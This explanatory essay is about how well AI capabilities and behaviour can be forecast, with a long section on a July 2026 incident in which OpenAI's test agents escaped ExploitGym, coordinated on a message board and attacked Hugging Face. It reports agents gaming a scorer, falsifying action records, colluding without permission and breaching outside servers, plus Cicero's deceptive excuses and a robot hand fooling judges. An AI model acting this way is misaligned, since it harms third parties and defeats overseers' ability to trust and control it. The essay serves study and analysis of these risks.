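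Benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, make it harder to dispute whether a forecast came true. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted future benchmark scores. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the contest and its follow-up as cases in which forecasters underestimated progress.

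Forecasts on Metaculus have done better than a simple rule that uses only base rates. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on a scoring scale across all questions and by 0.88 points on those about AI. So forecasters showed some skill on AI questions, though less than usual, possibly because those questions were harder.

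### Predicting the results of experiments

In the survey about insecure code, researchers judged the results of experiments they had not seen. Other studies have tested this ability using questions with clear right and wrong answers, usually by asking which of two methods will score higher.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 researchers who work on language models. Panels of five predicted which idea in each pair would work better, in a subject they knew, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Panel members agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, little more than the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins.

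The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and it got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. The difference was seven pairs on a subset chosen to be challenging, though the researchers describe it as a large margin. The model's 77% accuracy on the full test of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence. It also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen during training.

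Models without this fine-tuning scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That may slightly understate their performance, because each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the same idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary model could choose the better of two machine-learning programs more often than chance if it had a written description of the data. DeepSeek's V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. The model was much less reliable at ranking longer lists of programs.

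People sometimes predict better than models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o predicted 100 AI-related scientific advances from the same evidence. The people were better at judging whether an advance was feasible, how it would work and when it would happen. However, many of the events had already occurred, and the study relied on participants to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026.

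Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set a more demanding task, which was to predict the actual score of an experiment. Models read a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. The researchers measured the error as

|predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

and capped it at 2. For example, if a project's scores had typically changed by four points from one experiment to the next, a prediction that missed by two points would have an error of 0.5.

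Over 1,173 experiments, predicting that the score would stay the same as last time gave an average error of 0.61. Repeating experiments showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by late 2030, although this assumes that a curve fitted to past models will hold for another four years. Jaffe and Sherburn report no human predictions for this test, so the results don't show whether models or experts predict better.

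### Scores are easier to forecast than behaviour

The record of forecasts about dates and scores is more useful than the record for behaviour, even though many of those forecasts were badly wrong, because it covers dozens of milestones and benchmarks and anyone can calculate the errors. Most of the errors in the 2021 contest and the 2022 survey were in the same direction, so a forecaster could have improved on both by expecting faster progress. The 2016 survey suggests that this correction should not be applied everywhere.

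Forecasts of behaviour can't be corrected in the same way. Someone who learned from emergent misalignment to expect more surprises still would not know whether to look for hostility, flattery or something with no name yet. Forecasters do know what to look for when they predict a milestone or benchmark result, because someone has already described the ability and chosen a test for it.

Predicting how two methods will compare is closer to forecasting a score, because the researchers choose the measure in advance. The panels in Wen and colleagues' study still did no better than chance. The respondents in Evans's survey had a harder problem, because the effect appeared in answers unrelated to the training task. Someone could have forecast exactly how often GPT-4o would write insecure code without predicting the effect.

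Once researchers know about a behaviour, forecasts of how capable models will be can help them estimate how common it will become. Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker OpenAI models, and other researchers found more of it in larger models in most of the model families they tested. A forecaster who had seen those results could reasonably have expected a stronger model of the same type, trained on the same insecure code, to give harmful answers more often.

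## The Hugging Face attack, July 2026: agents acting together outside their test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could use a computer and work on one task for days. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might cheat on their objectives or collude, and people now disagree about whether those warnings predicted the attack.

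Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents reasoned and cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

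### The test and the message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability can't be used to get the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks at roughly 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

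Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for another way to pass. Of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, 93% were among the 198 impossible ones, so an impossible task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents leave notes asking one another for a missing file, and the notes grow into a message board |
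| 26 June–4 July | Agents in an ExploitGym test take control of an internal OpenAI service, exchange messages through it and eventually overload it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI replaces the service, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board, where 53 of them post 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one |
| 10 July | Agents obtain login details for Hugging Face accounts |
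| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and announces this publicly |

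Between 8 and 13 July, the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks.

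The agents organised themselves to a degree that surprised the investigators. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that others could learn from the result. On 9 July, an agent created the first personal mailbox on the board, but it never received a message. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and the habit spread.

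More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* online pointed out one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

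At first, most people thought the agents wanted to steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym. Hugging Face's investigators came to a similar view, and OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", so that the agents could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

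OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Their mistaken expectation came from reading the research paper on ExploitGym. A forecaster could find possible exploits in hide-and-seek by studying the simulator, but studying the real scoring system in this case would have suggested that the agents had no reason to attack anyone.

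The METR account is the better evidence of motive because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, but it has serious weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The 700 agents may also have had more than one aim. The agent that sent out hundreds of assignments hoped, without good evidence, that Hugging Face's systems helped to run the test.

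Both accounts describe reward hacking, since the agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. Some also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain commands that differ from the ones the agents ran. All the cases the investigators found were small trials. The agents' reasoning shows that they meant to deceive the automated scorer and hardly considered human readers, but investigators were reading the same records.

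### How OpenAI trained the agents

OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning on assigned tasks, in which agents could divide up work and share information. This training differs from self-play, so the attack is useful here mainly as a comparison.

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents had written during earlier training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It gained access to the hidden program, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during one training run. In rare cases, agents improvised ways to communicate when their official collaboration tool was switched off, and training reinforced this too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication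 stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

These findings make the attack look less mysterious, but they come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training from the researchers' report. A rising rate also doesn't show which rewards caused the increase.

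The agents' behaviour also depended on the test conditions. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could cut the model's tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A forecast of the model's behaviour would therefore have needed to specify the conditions in which it would run.

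### What earlier warnings had covered

In this case, a first-level forecast would be that the agents would score well on ExploitGym. A second-level forecast would be that they would do something their developers had not seen before. A third-level forecast would include the kind of behaviour, such as cheating the scorer or cooperating without permission. A fourth-level forecast would be that the agents would set up a message board and attack Hugging Face to learn about the scorer.

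*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated reward hacking with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might therefore disable its own vision. The paper also warned that an agent with enough freedom to act might tamper with whatever calculates its reward, which is very close to what the ExploitGym agents tried to do ten years later.

The warning about cooperation is more recent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion, or unwanted cooperation between AI systems, as one of three main ways groups of agents could fail. On 19 May 2026, METR published a report, cited by Wijk and colleagues, which found that current AI agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. This warning was more useful for anyone planning the July tests because it concerned recent systems and identified hard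 tasks as a condition that made the behaviour more likely.

OpenAI's view of the risks before the test is harder to establish. It wrote in its technical report that the controls on the test environment were meant to prevent unauthorised network activity, among other things, based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI had therefore considered that agents might try to access systems without permission. But it wrote this explanation after the attack, and the explanation doesn't include how likely OpenAI had thought the controls were to fail.

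| Date | Source | Behaviour it anticipated | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | An agent tampers with the system that rewards it | Third |
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues | Agents cooperate in ways that people don't want | Third |
| May 2026 | METR | Agents break rules and deceive on hard tasks | Third |
| Before July 2026, described in August | OpenAI | Agents reach parts of the network they shouldn't | Third |

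A forecaster who had seen OpenAI's internal records in early July could reasonably have made a more specific prediction, that agents would set up another message board and perhaps misuse Hugging Face accounts again. Agents had been using message boards since May. Twice that month, agents in training had also used other people's Hugging Face login details without permission, although OpenAI has no evidence that the second incident was connected to the attack.

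But the people who needed this information did not have all of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the messages were. We would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless to judge how informative this one was, even though it looks like an obvious warning now.

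### Does a general warning count as a forecast?

California sued OpenAI over the attack and related incidents on 16 November 2026, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

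There is a good case that researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour. The 2016 paper explained that a capable system optimising an imperfect measure of success may find it easier to interfere with the measure than to do the task. This conditional prediction is useful even without a date. OpenAI also calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and links to its own work on it from a decade ago. These warnings seem relevant to the attack, in which agents spent days trying to fool a scorer.

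The case against calling the 2016 paper and the 2025 report forecasts is that they could hardly have been wrong. Neither named a system, a date or a probability for such an attack, so neither would have failed as a prediction if no such attack had happened by 2026, or even by 2040. The 2016 paper discussed five types of problem, and the 2025 report listed three types of failure and seven risk factors, so many different incidents would have matched at least one of them.

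One investigator's surprise supports this objection. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things Cotra was "very wrong about" when she began the investigation, after OpenAI had announced the attack. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or perhaps that one agent had created several others, and that they wanted the answer keys. She had not expected the scale of the messaging, the agents' willingness to put their own tasks at risk for others, or their efforts to falsify records. This is one person's recollection, and she lists only her mistakes, but she was an expert who knew the general warnings and the basic outcome, and she still got most of the important details wrong.

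Part of the disagreement comes from using different standards. A company may need to guard against an event that it thinks probably won't happen. Suppose isolating a test more securely costs $100,000 and prevents an attack that would cost $10 million. The isolation is worth paying for if the chance of an attack is above 1%. A forecaster who put the chance at 5% would have expected no attack but should still have recommended the isolation. California could therefore be right that OpenAI should have taken more precautions, even if nobody forecast the attack.

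To turn the warnings into forecasts, someone at OpenAI would have needed to ask separate questions with deadlines. On 7 July, they could have asked whether at least ten agents would exchange unauthorised messages within a week. Given what had happened since May, 80% would have been a reasonable answer, with a Brier score of 0.04. They could also have asked whether agents would break into another company's servers that week. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so a forecaster relying on past cases might have said 5% and scored 0.90. These questions and numbers are easy to choose in hindsight, but they show that the messaging was much more predictable than the attack, which people miss when they ask only whether the whole incident was foreseeable.

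Cotra has since come closer to making a forecast. In late August 2026, she wrote that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, leading AI agents will likely be able to keep a hidden "rogue deployment" running inside an AI company, operating there without the company's permission. But "likely" is not a numerical probability, and it will be hard to tell whether agents have this capability unless someone tests for it or catches them using it.

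## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table rates nine cases on the four levels of forecast. "On record" means someone published the forecast before the result. "Possible" means apparently nobody did, but somebody had enough information to make a reasonable one. "No" means nobody could have made it reliably without running the system.

| Case | It will succeed | It will do something new | The kind of novelty | The particular strategy |
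|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | On record, with odds | On record | Possible | No |
| Libratus | On record, with odds | On record | On record for limping, possible for overbets | No |
| Hide-and-seek | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible for ramps, no for box surfing |
| AlphaStar | On record, with dates | Possible | No | No |
| Diplomacy agents | On record | Possible | Possible | No |
| KataGo's adversary | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
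| Language-model self-play | Possible | No agreed case yet | No agreed case yet | No agreed case yet |
| Emergent misalignment | Possible | On record | No | No |
| Hugging Face attack | Possible | On record | On record | No |

In the last two rows, success means writing insecure code and scoring well on the hacking test. The Diplomacy entry is a correct warning that self-play alone might not be enough.

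Forecasts of more detailed outcomes are rarer and vaguer. People put odds or dates on the success of AlphaGo, Libratus and AlphaStar. In four cases someone predicted that something new would appear but gave no probability, and nobody named a particular strategy in advance.

The more detailed forecasts were no less accurate than the others. All four forecasts of something new came true, while bookmakers gave Libratus at most a 20% chance and it won easily. But those four forecasts were so vague that they could hardly have failed, whereas the match could prove the bookmakers wrong.

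There are exceptions to the pattern. In hide-and-seek, a careful reader of the rules could have predicted particular strategies, such as locking the ramps away. With emergent misalignment, researchers found the actual result surprising even when they saw it on a list of possible results. Forecasting also became easier after a first result, as with the attacks on KataGo.

The "possible" entries are probably too generous, because anyone grading these cases knows the answers and can search the old records for clues that fit. The entries for overbets and ramps are the best supported, because a forecaster could have worked out both from the rules. The entry for KataGo's adversary depends on a few known weaknesses that looked less important at the time than they do now.

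### The argument from superior skill

One explanation for the last column is that these systems play better than the people trying to predict them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, developed this idea in a series of essays from October 2008, now on the website LessWrong. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well, so a weaker player can't predict all of the stronger player's moves.

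Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, argues that believing Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than some lesser grandmaster doesn't change an amateur's guess at either player's next move. The amateur can only pick whatever looks best to an amateur, so the guess is the same for both players. The belief changes only the forecast of the result, because the amateur gives a higher probability to the final positions in which Kasparov has won. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns.

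This kind of prediction also works for systems that aren't intelligent. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday without knowing when the heating will switch on. We need to know the goal and have evidence that the system can reach it from wherever it starts.

In several of the nine cases, forecasters lacked knowledge of either the system's goal or its strength. Before the Lee match, they knew AlphaGo's goal but not its current strength. After the Hugging Face attack, most people misjudged the agents' goal. KataGo is a more serious problem for the argument, because its goal and its superhuman strength were both well known, yet it lost almost every game to a program that beginners could beat.

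Superior skill also doesn't explain some of the surprises. The hide-and-seek agents were tiny networks with no general advantage over their designers, who could have discovered box surfing by testing the controls. KataGo's adversary played Go very badly by ordinary standards, yet experts did not foresee its strategy.

Chance can make a strategy unpredictable even when no skill is involved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which small self-copying programs mutated and competed inside a computer. Richard Lenski's team tested whether the programs would evolve the ability to check if two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations did, each with a different solution, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some populations went through harmful mutations along the way, including two that halved the programs'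 fitness. Someone who had seen these results could give the next population about a 50% chance of success but could not predict its solution.

AlphaGo's training also involved chance, and if it had been trained again, it might never have considered move 37. The entries in the last column of the table therefore have at least three causes: superior skill, chance in training, and designers not checking what their rules allowed, which is the only one of the three that is easy to fix.

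### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a parallel argument about history in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. He extended the point about discoveries to machines, arguing that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

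An unfamiliar strategy is future knowledge in this sense. A Go player in 2015 would have had to discover move 37 to describe it and explain why it was good. Popper's argument also covers the ring attack that beat KataGo, because it doesn't depend on one player being stronger than another. Anyone who had described that attack in detail beforehand would have discovered it.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. The paper opens with a 1960 remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener was forecasting that machines would do something new, about 30 years before TD-Gammon changed how experts played backgammon. A general forecast like his can be correct even if a machine's exact actions are impossible to predict.

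### What these arguments leave open

Yudkowsky's argument rules out predicting every move, but a forecaster may still predict most of them. Someone who predicts each of a program's moves with 90% accuracy has a 0.9^100 chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of getting 100 in a row right. That person could still be a much weaker player than the program, because the 10% they miss may include the moves that decide the game. Unfamiliar strategies are likely to be among the misses, so high average accuracy is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict them.

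Both arguments also allow forecasts of general kinds of behaviour. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will tend to happen under stated conditions, as economists do. One such forecast is that a strong poker program will overbet when its opponent is unlikely to hold the best hand. To make it, a person needs to understand only one feature of the game and does not need to play as well as Libratus.

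Finally, a forecaster who can run AlphaGo on a given position can say what it will probably play. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because the forecaster can also play as well as AlphaGo by copying it. Popper's argument concerns a predictor's own future results, so it leaves open whether a large, fast machine could predict a smaller one. The obstacle is then practical, since repeating the calculation behind Libratus's strategy would take a very large amount of computing. The forecast would also just be the result of that calculation, obtained early.

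Computer science doesn't rule out these options, although some writers think it does. Alan Turing showed that no single method can answer certain questions about every possible program, but this doesn't prevent us from answering them for a particular one. Lehman and colleagues cite his work for the claim that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* goes too far in claiming that we can't predict the results of any moderately complex program, and that nobody should therefore have been surprised by move 37. A sorting program can be thousands of lines long, and we still know that its output will be in order. The article is more convincing when it points out that AlphaGo chose move 37 in the same way as its ordinary moves, although it also wrongly states that an earlier AlphaGo lost to Fan Hui.

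### A base rate for unfamiliar strategies

The cases can also be used to estimate roughly how likely the next successful self-play system is to do something experts have not seen. The count below includes programs up to 2022 that trained largely by self-play and matched, or nearly matched, leading human players. It includes only one program per game, to avoid counting closely related programs twice. This excludes AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, as well as Pluribus, a six-player poker program that, according to Dharna and colleagues, extended Libratus's use of overbets.

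Seven programs qualify: TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, AlphaZero, Libratus, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Diplodocus. Experts described unfamiliar strategies in all of them except OpenAI Five. Dharna and colleagues mention its success but don't describe how it played, so it counts here as having no unfamiliar strategy, though Dota players may well have noticed some.

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a count into a probability for the next case:

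(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of cases and s is the number in which the event happened. The rule follows from assuming that, before any cases are seen, every underlying rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. It prevents a short run of successes from producing a forecast of 100%. For six out of seven, the rule gives 7/9, or 78%. Seven cases are very few, and on the same assumptions there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the true rate is below 53%.

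| Systems counted | With unfamiliar strategies | Estimate for the next system |
|---|---|---|
| The seven programs | 6 of 7 | 78% |
| The same, with DeepMind's three counted as one | 4 of 5 | 71% |
| The seven, plus five imaginary top-level programs with unremarkable play | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| The seven, plus six known failures | 6 of 13 | 47% |
| The same, plus 20 imaginary unpublished failures | 6 of 33 | 20% |

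The six known failures are Claudico, DORA in seven-player Diplomacy, AlphaStar without human data, and one early attempt each at Othello, Go and chess. Claudico made strange bets, but it lost, so its bets don't count as an effective strategy.

The first three rows show estimates of how often a program that reaches the top human level will also play in an unfamiliar way. The last two show estimates of how often a self-play project will achieve both. The first kind of estimate is useful to a forecaster who has just seen a program beat the world champion. A forecaster assessing a project before training begins needs the second kind, which is hard to estimate because laboratories seldom publish their failures.

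Forecasters could have done this calculation before AlphaGo's match, though with much less data. TD-Gammon was the only program on the list at the time, and one case out of one gives a probability of 2/3. Multiplying this by the crowd's 65% chance of a win gives 43% for a win that included unfamiliar play. That forecast would have been modest, but nothing published at the time about AlphaGo's style included a number.

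### Why collections of surprises can't supply the rate

Published collections contain many more surprises than this count, but their editors sought them out. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes through mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, who study programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers who had told them such stories before.

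The 90 submissions Lehman received don't show how often experiments produce surprises. If the people who received his request had run 1,000 experiments between them, 90 surprises would be a rate of 9%. If they had run 100,000, the rate would be 0.09%.

Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. They may be right, because researchers often fix a strange result and publish only the final experiment, and many surprises probably go unreported. But the collections also leave out an unknown number of ordinary experiments, so they can't show how frequent surprises are. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often they are surprised.

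Lenski's experiment avoids this problem because his team ran many populations under the same conditions and counted all of them. The 50% success rate is a proper base rate, though only for that task in that software.

The collections are more useful for forecasting kinds of behaviour, because similar tricks recur across different methods. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly. Some grew tall and fell over, which moved their centre of mass a long way without walking. Dharna and colleagues report that reinforcement learning later found closely related solutions. They also describe a six-legged robot that evolved to move upside down without using its feet, and a simulated humanoid that learned through reinforcement learning to travel on its hips. These examples give some reason to predict that a simulated walker rewarded only for speed will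 avoid normal walking, but they don't show how often this will happen.

Experience may help with such forecasts. Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although new simulations still sometimes produce comical results. They offer no test of this claim, and researchers could get the same impression by remembering their good guesses better than their bad ones.

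### New to whom, and when

Whether a strategy counts as new can depend on whether it is found a few years earlier or later. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) is a 2022 method for training agents to influence how their opponents learn. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with M-FOS found a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson had already described in 2012.

An extortionist bases each move only on the previous round. The table gives an example with the same jail terms as before (two years each if both lie, seven each if both confess).

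| Previous round | Chance that the extortionist lies |
|---|---|
| Both players lied | 75% |
| Only the other player confessed | 35% |
| Only the extortionist confessed | 40% |
| Both players confessed | 0% |

These probabilities enforce a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run averages:

7 − extortionist's years = 2 × (7 − other player's years)

Measured against a sentence of seven years each, the extortionist always saves twice as much time as the other player. If the other player lies every time, the extortionist confesses in about 38% of rounds and serves an average of 1.6 years per round, while the other player serves 4.3. Both would serve two years if both always lied. The other player still can't do better than always lying, because any retaliation that lengthens the extortionist's sentence also lengthens their own.

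Game theorists had studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for decades before Press and Dyson described extortion strategies in 2012. Dharna and colleagues point out that if M-FOS had existed in 2011, its agents would have made the discovery first. In 2022 they rediscovered it, although they had no prior knowledge of it. The strategy was therefore familiar to experts in game theory, but it might not have been to an economist who had not read Press and Dyson. The M-FOS researchers were still surprised that their agents found it, so a forecast that the agents would surprise the researchers could have come true while a forecast that they would find a strategy unknown to experts failed.

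Even the person who built a system can't always tell at first whether its result is new. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn used a search program to design experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked in a way that classical physics can't explain. He gave it two photon sources, each able to produce pairs with three linked states, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found a design with ten. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days to work out that it had rediscovered a technique from an experiment that Leonard Mandel's group published in 1991.

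Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that nobody had previously connected Mandel's technique with this kind of entanglement. Physicists already knew the technique, although Krenn did not, but applying it this way was new to the field. A panel judging whether the program had done something unfamiliar could reasonably have answered yes or no, depending on which of these facts it considered.

### What changes in open-ended domains

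Overbets and ramp-locking were predictable because the rules were clear. Outside games, many constraints are unwritten. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot plasma in a fusion experiment. The controller stabilised the plasma using coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were surprised that this worked and asked the team not to do it again. They would never have designed such a controller, but nobody had given the program a rule against using those coils. A forecaster could at least have listed the coils the controller was able to use, whereas a list of everything an agent with internet access could use would have no obvious end.

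A checkable score also makes behaviour easier to predict. The final board in Go determines who won, so a program can't win by misleading a judge. In another of Dharna and colleagues' examples, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. To predict this, a forecaster would have had to consider what the judges could see as well as the task. The same applies when an AI model is the judge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were responding to a scoring check that OpenAI hadn't switched on, so their beliefs about the score affected their behaviour more than the score itself did.

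Simulations that are easy to run can both help and hinder forecasting. They let a forecaster train several copies of a system and see which strategies recur, which is often the only practical way to predict a particular strategy. They also give the system hundreds of millions of attempts to find a strange strategy, as in hide-and-seek. A system that learns from a few thousand real-world trials may find fewer strange strategies, but the forecaster will have less evidence about them. The forecaster also can't rerun a financial market or a company's network with the same people knowing only what they knew the first time.

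The presence of other parties who adapt is probably the most important difference. In machine learning, P(s′ | s, a) usually stands for the probability that action a, taken in situation s, leads to situation s′. Training normally treats these probabilities as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues argue that once a system with policy π is in use, people and other programs respond to it, so that

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

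The same action in the same situation then has different consequences depending on who takes it. Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Each program does what its designers asked, and a forecaster who studied only one of them would not have predicted the result.

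They also argue that a strategy based on past regularities undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits them, the more reason others have to change. Their position paper doesn't test this claim on a deployed system, but Cicero, the Diplomacy program that negotiates in language, provides a small example. Its developers filtered out messages that didn't match its plans or that gave away an advantage. When it was about to betray an ally, every honest message failed the filter, so it sent nothing. Afterwards, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, an excuse it had probably picked up from human games. The expert player Markus Zijlstra says the excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. A forecast based on the first few uses would have overestimated how well it worked later.

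Opponents adapt in closed games too. The professionals changed their tactics against Libratus, and KataGo lost to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. But the rules of a closed game stay fixed, and in a two-player zero-sum game, a program that reached an equilibrium would be safe from any such adaptation. Markets and institutions have no such safe strategy, and their rules can change. Trivedi and colleagues add that developers can change an AI system in days, while organisations take months and laws or social habits can take years. A forecast about such a system may therefore be right for the first few weeks and wrong a year later, once others have had time to respond.

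## Methods for forecasting behaviour before a system is trained or released

Most of the forecasts in the nine cases came from expert judgement, though someone could also have forecast Libratus's overbets from a solved toy game. Researchers have also developed more systematic methods, which extrapolate from smaller or unfinished systems, search a simulation for strategies, or measure activity inside a network. Most of these methods require someone to name the score or behaviour in advance.

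### Predicting strength from compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how performance will change with more computing power, more data or a larger network. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested one for self-play in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions during training and rated them by having them play each other. Perfect play is rated 0, so weaker play is rated below 0.

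Jones then took the best rating achieved with each amount of compute and fitted a sloping line:

rating = −4,400 − 430 × s + 510 × log₁₀ C

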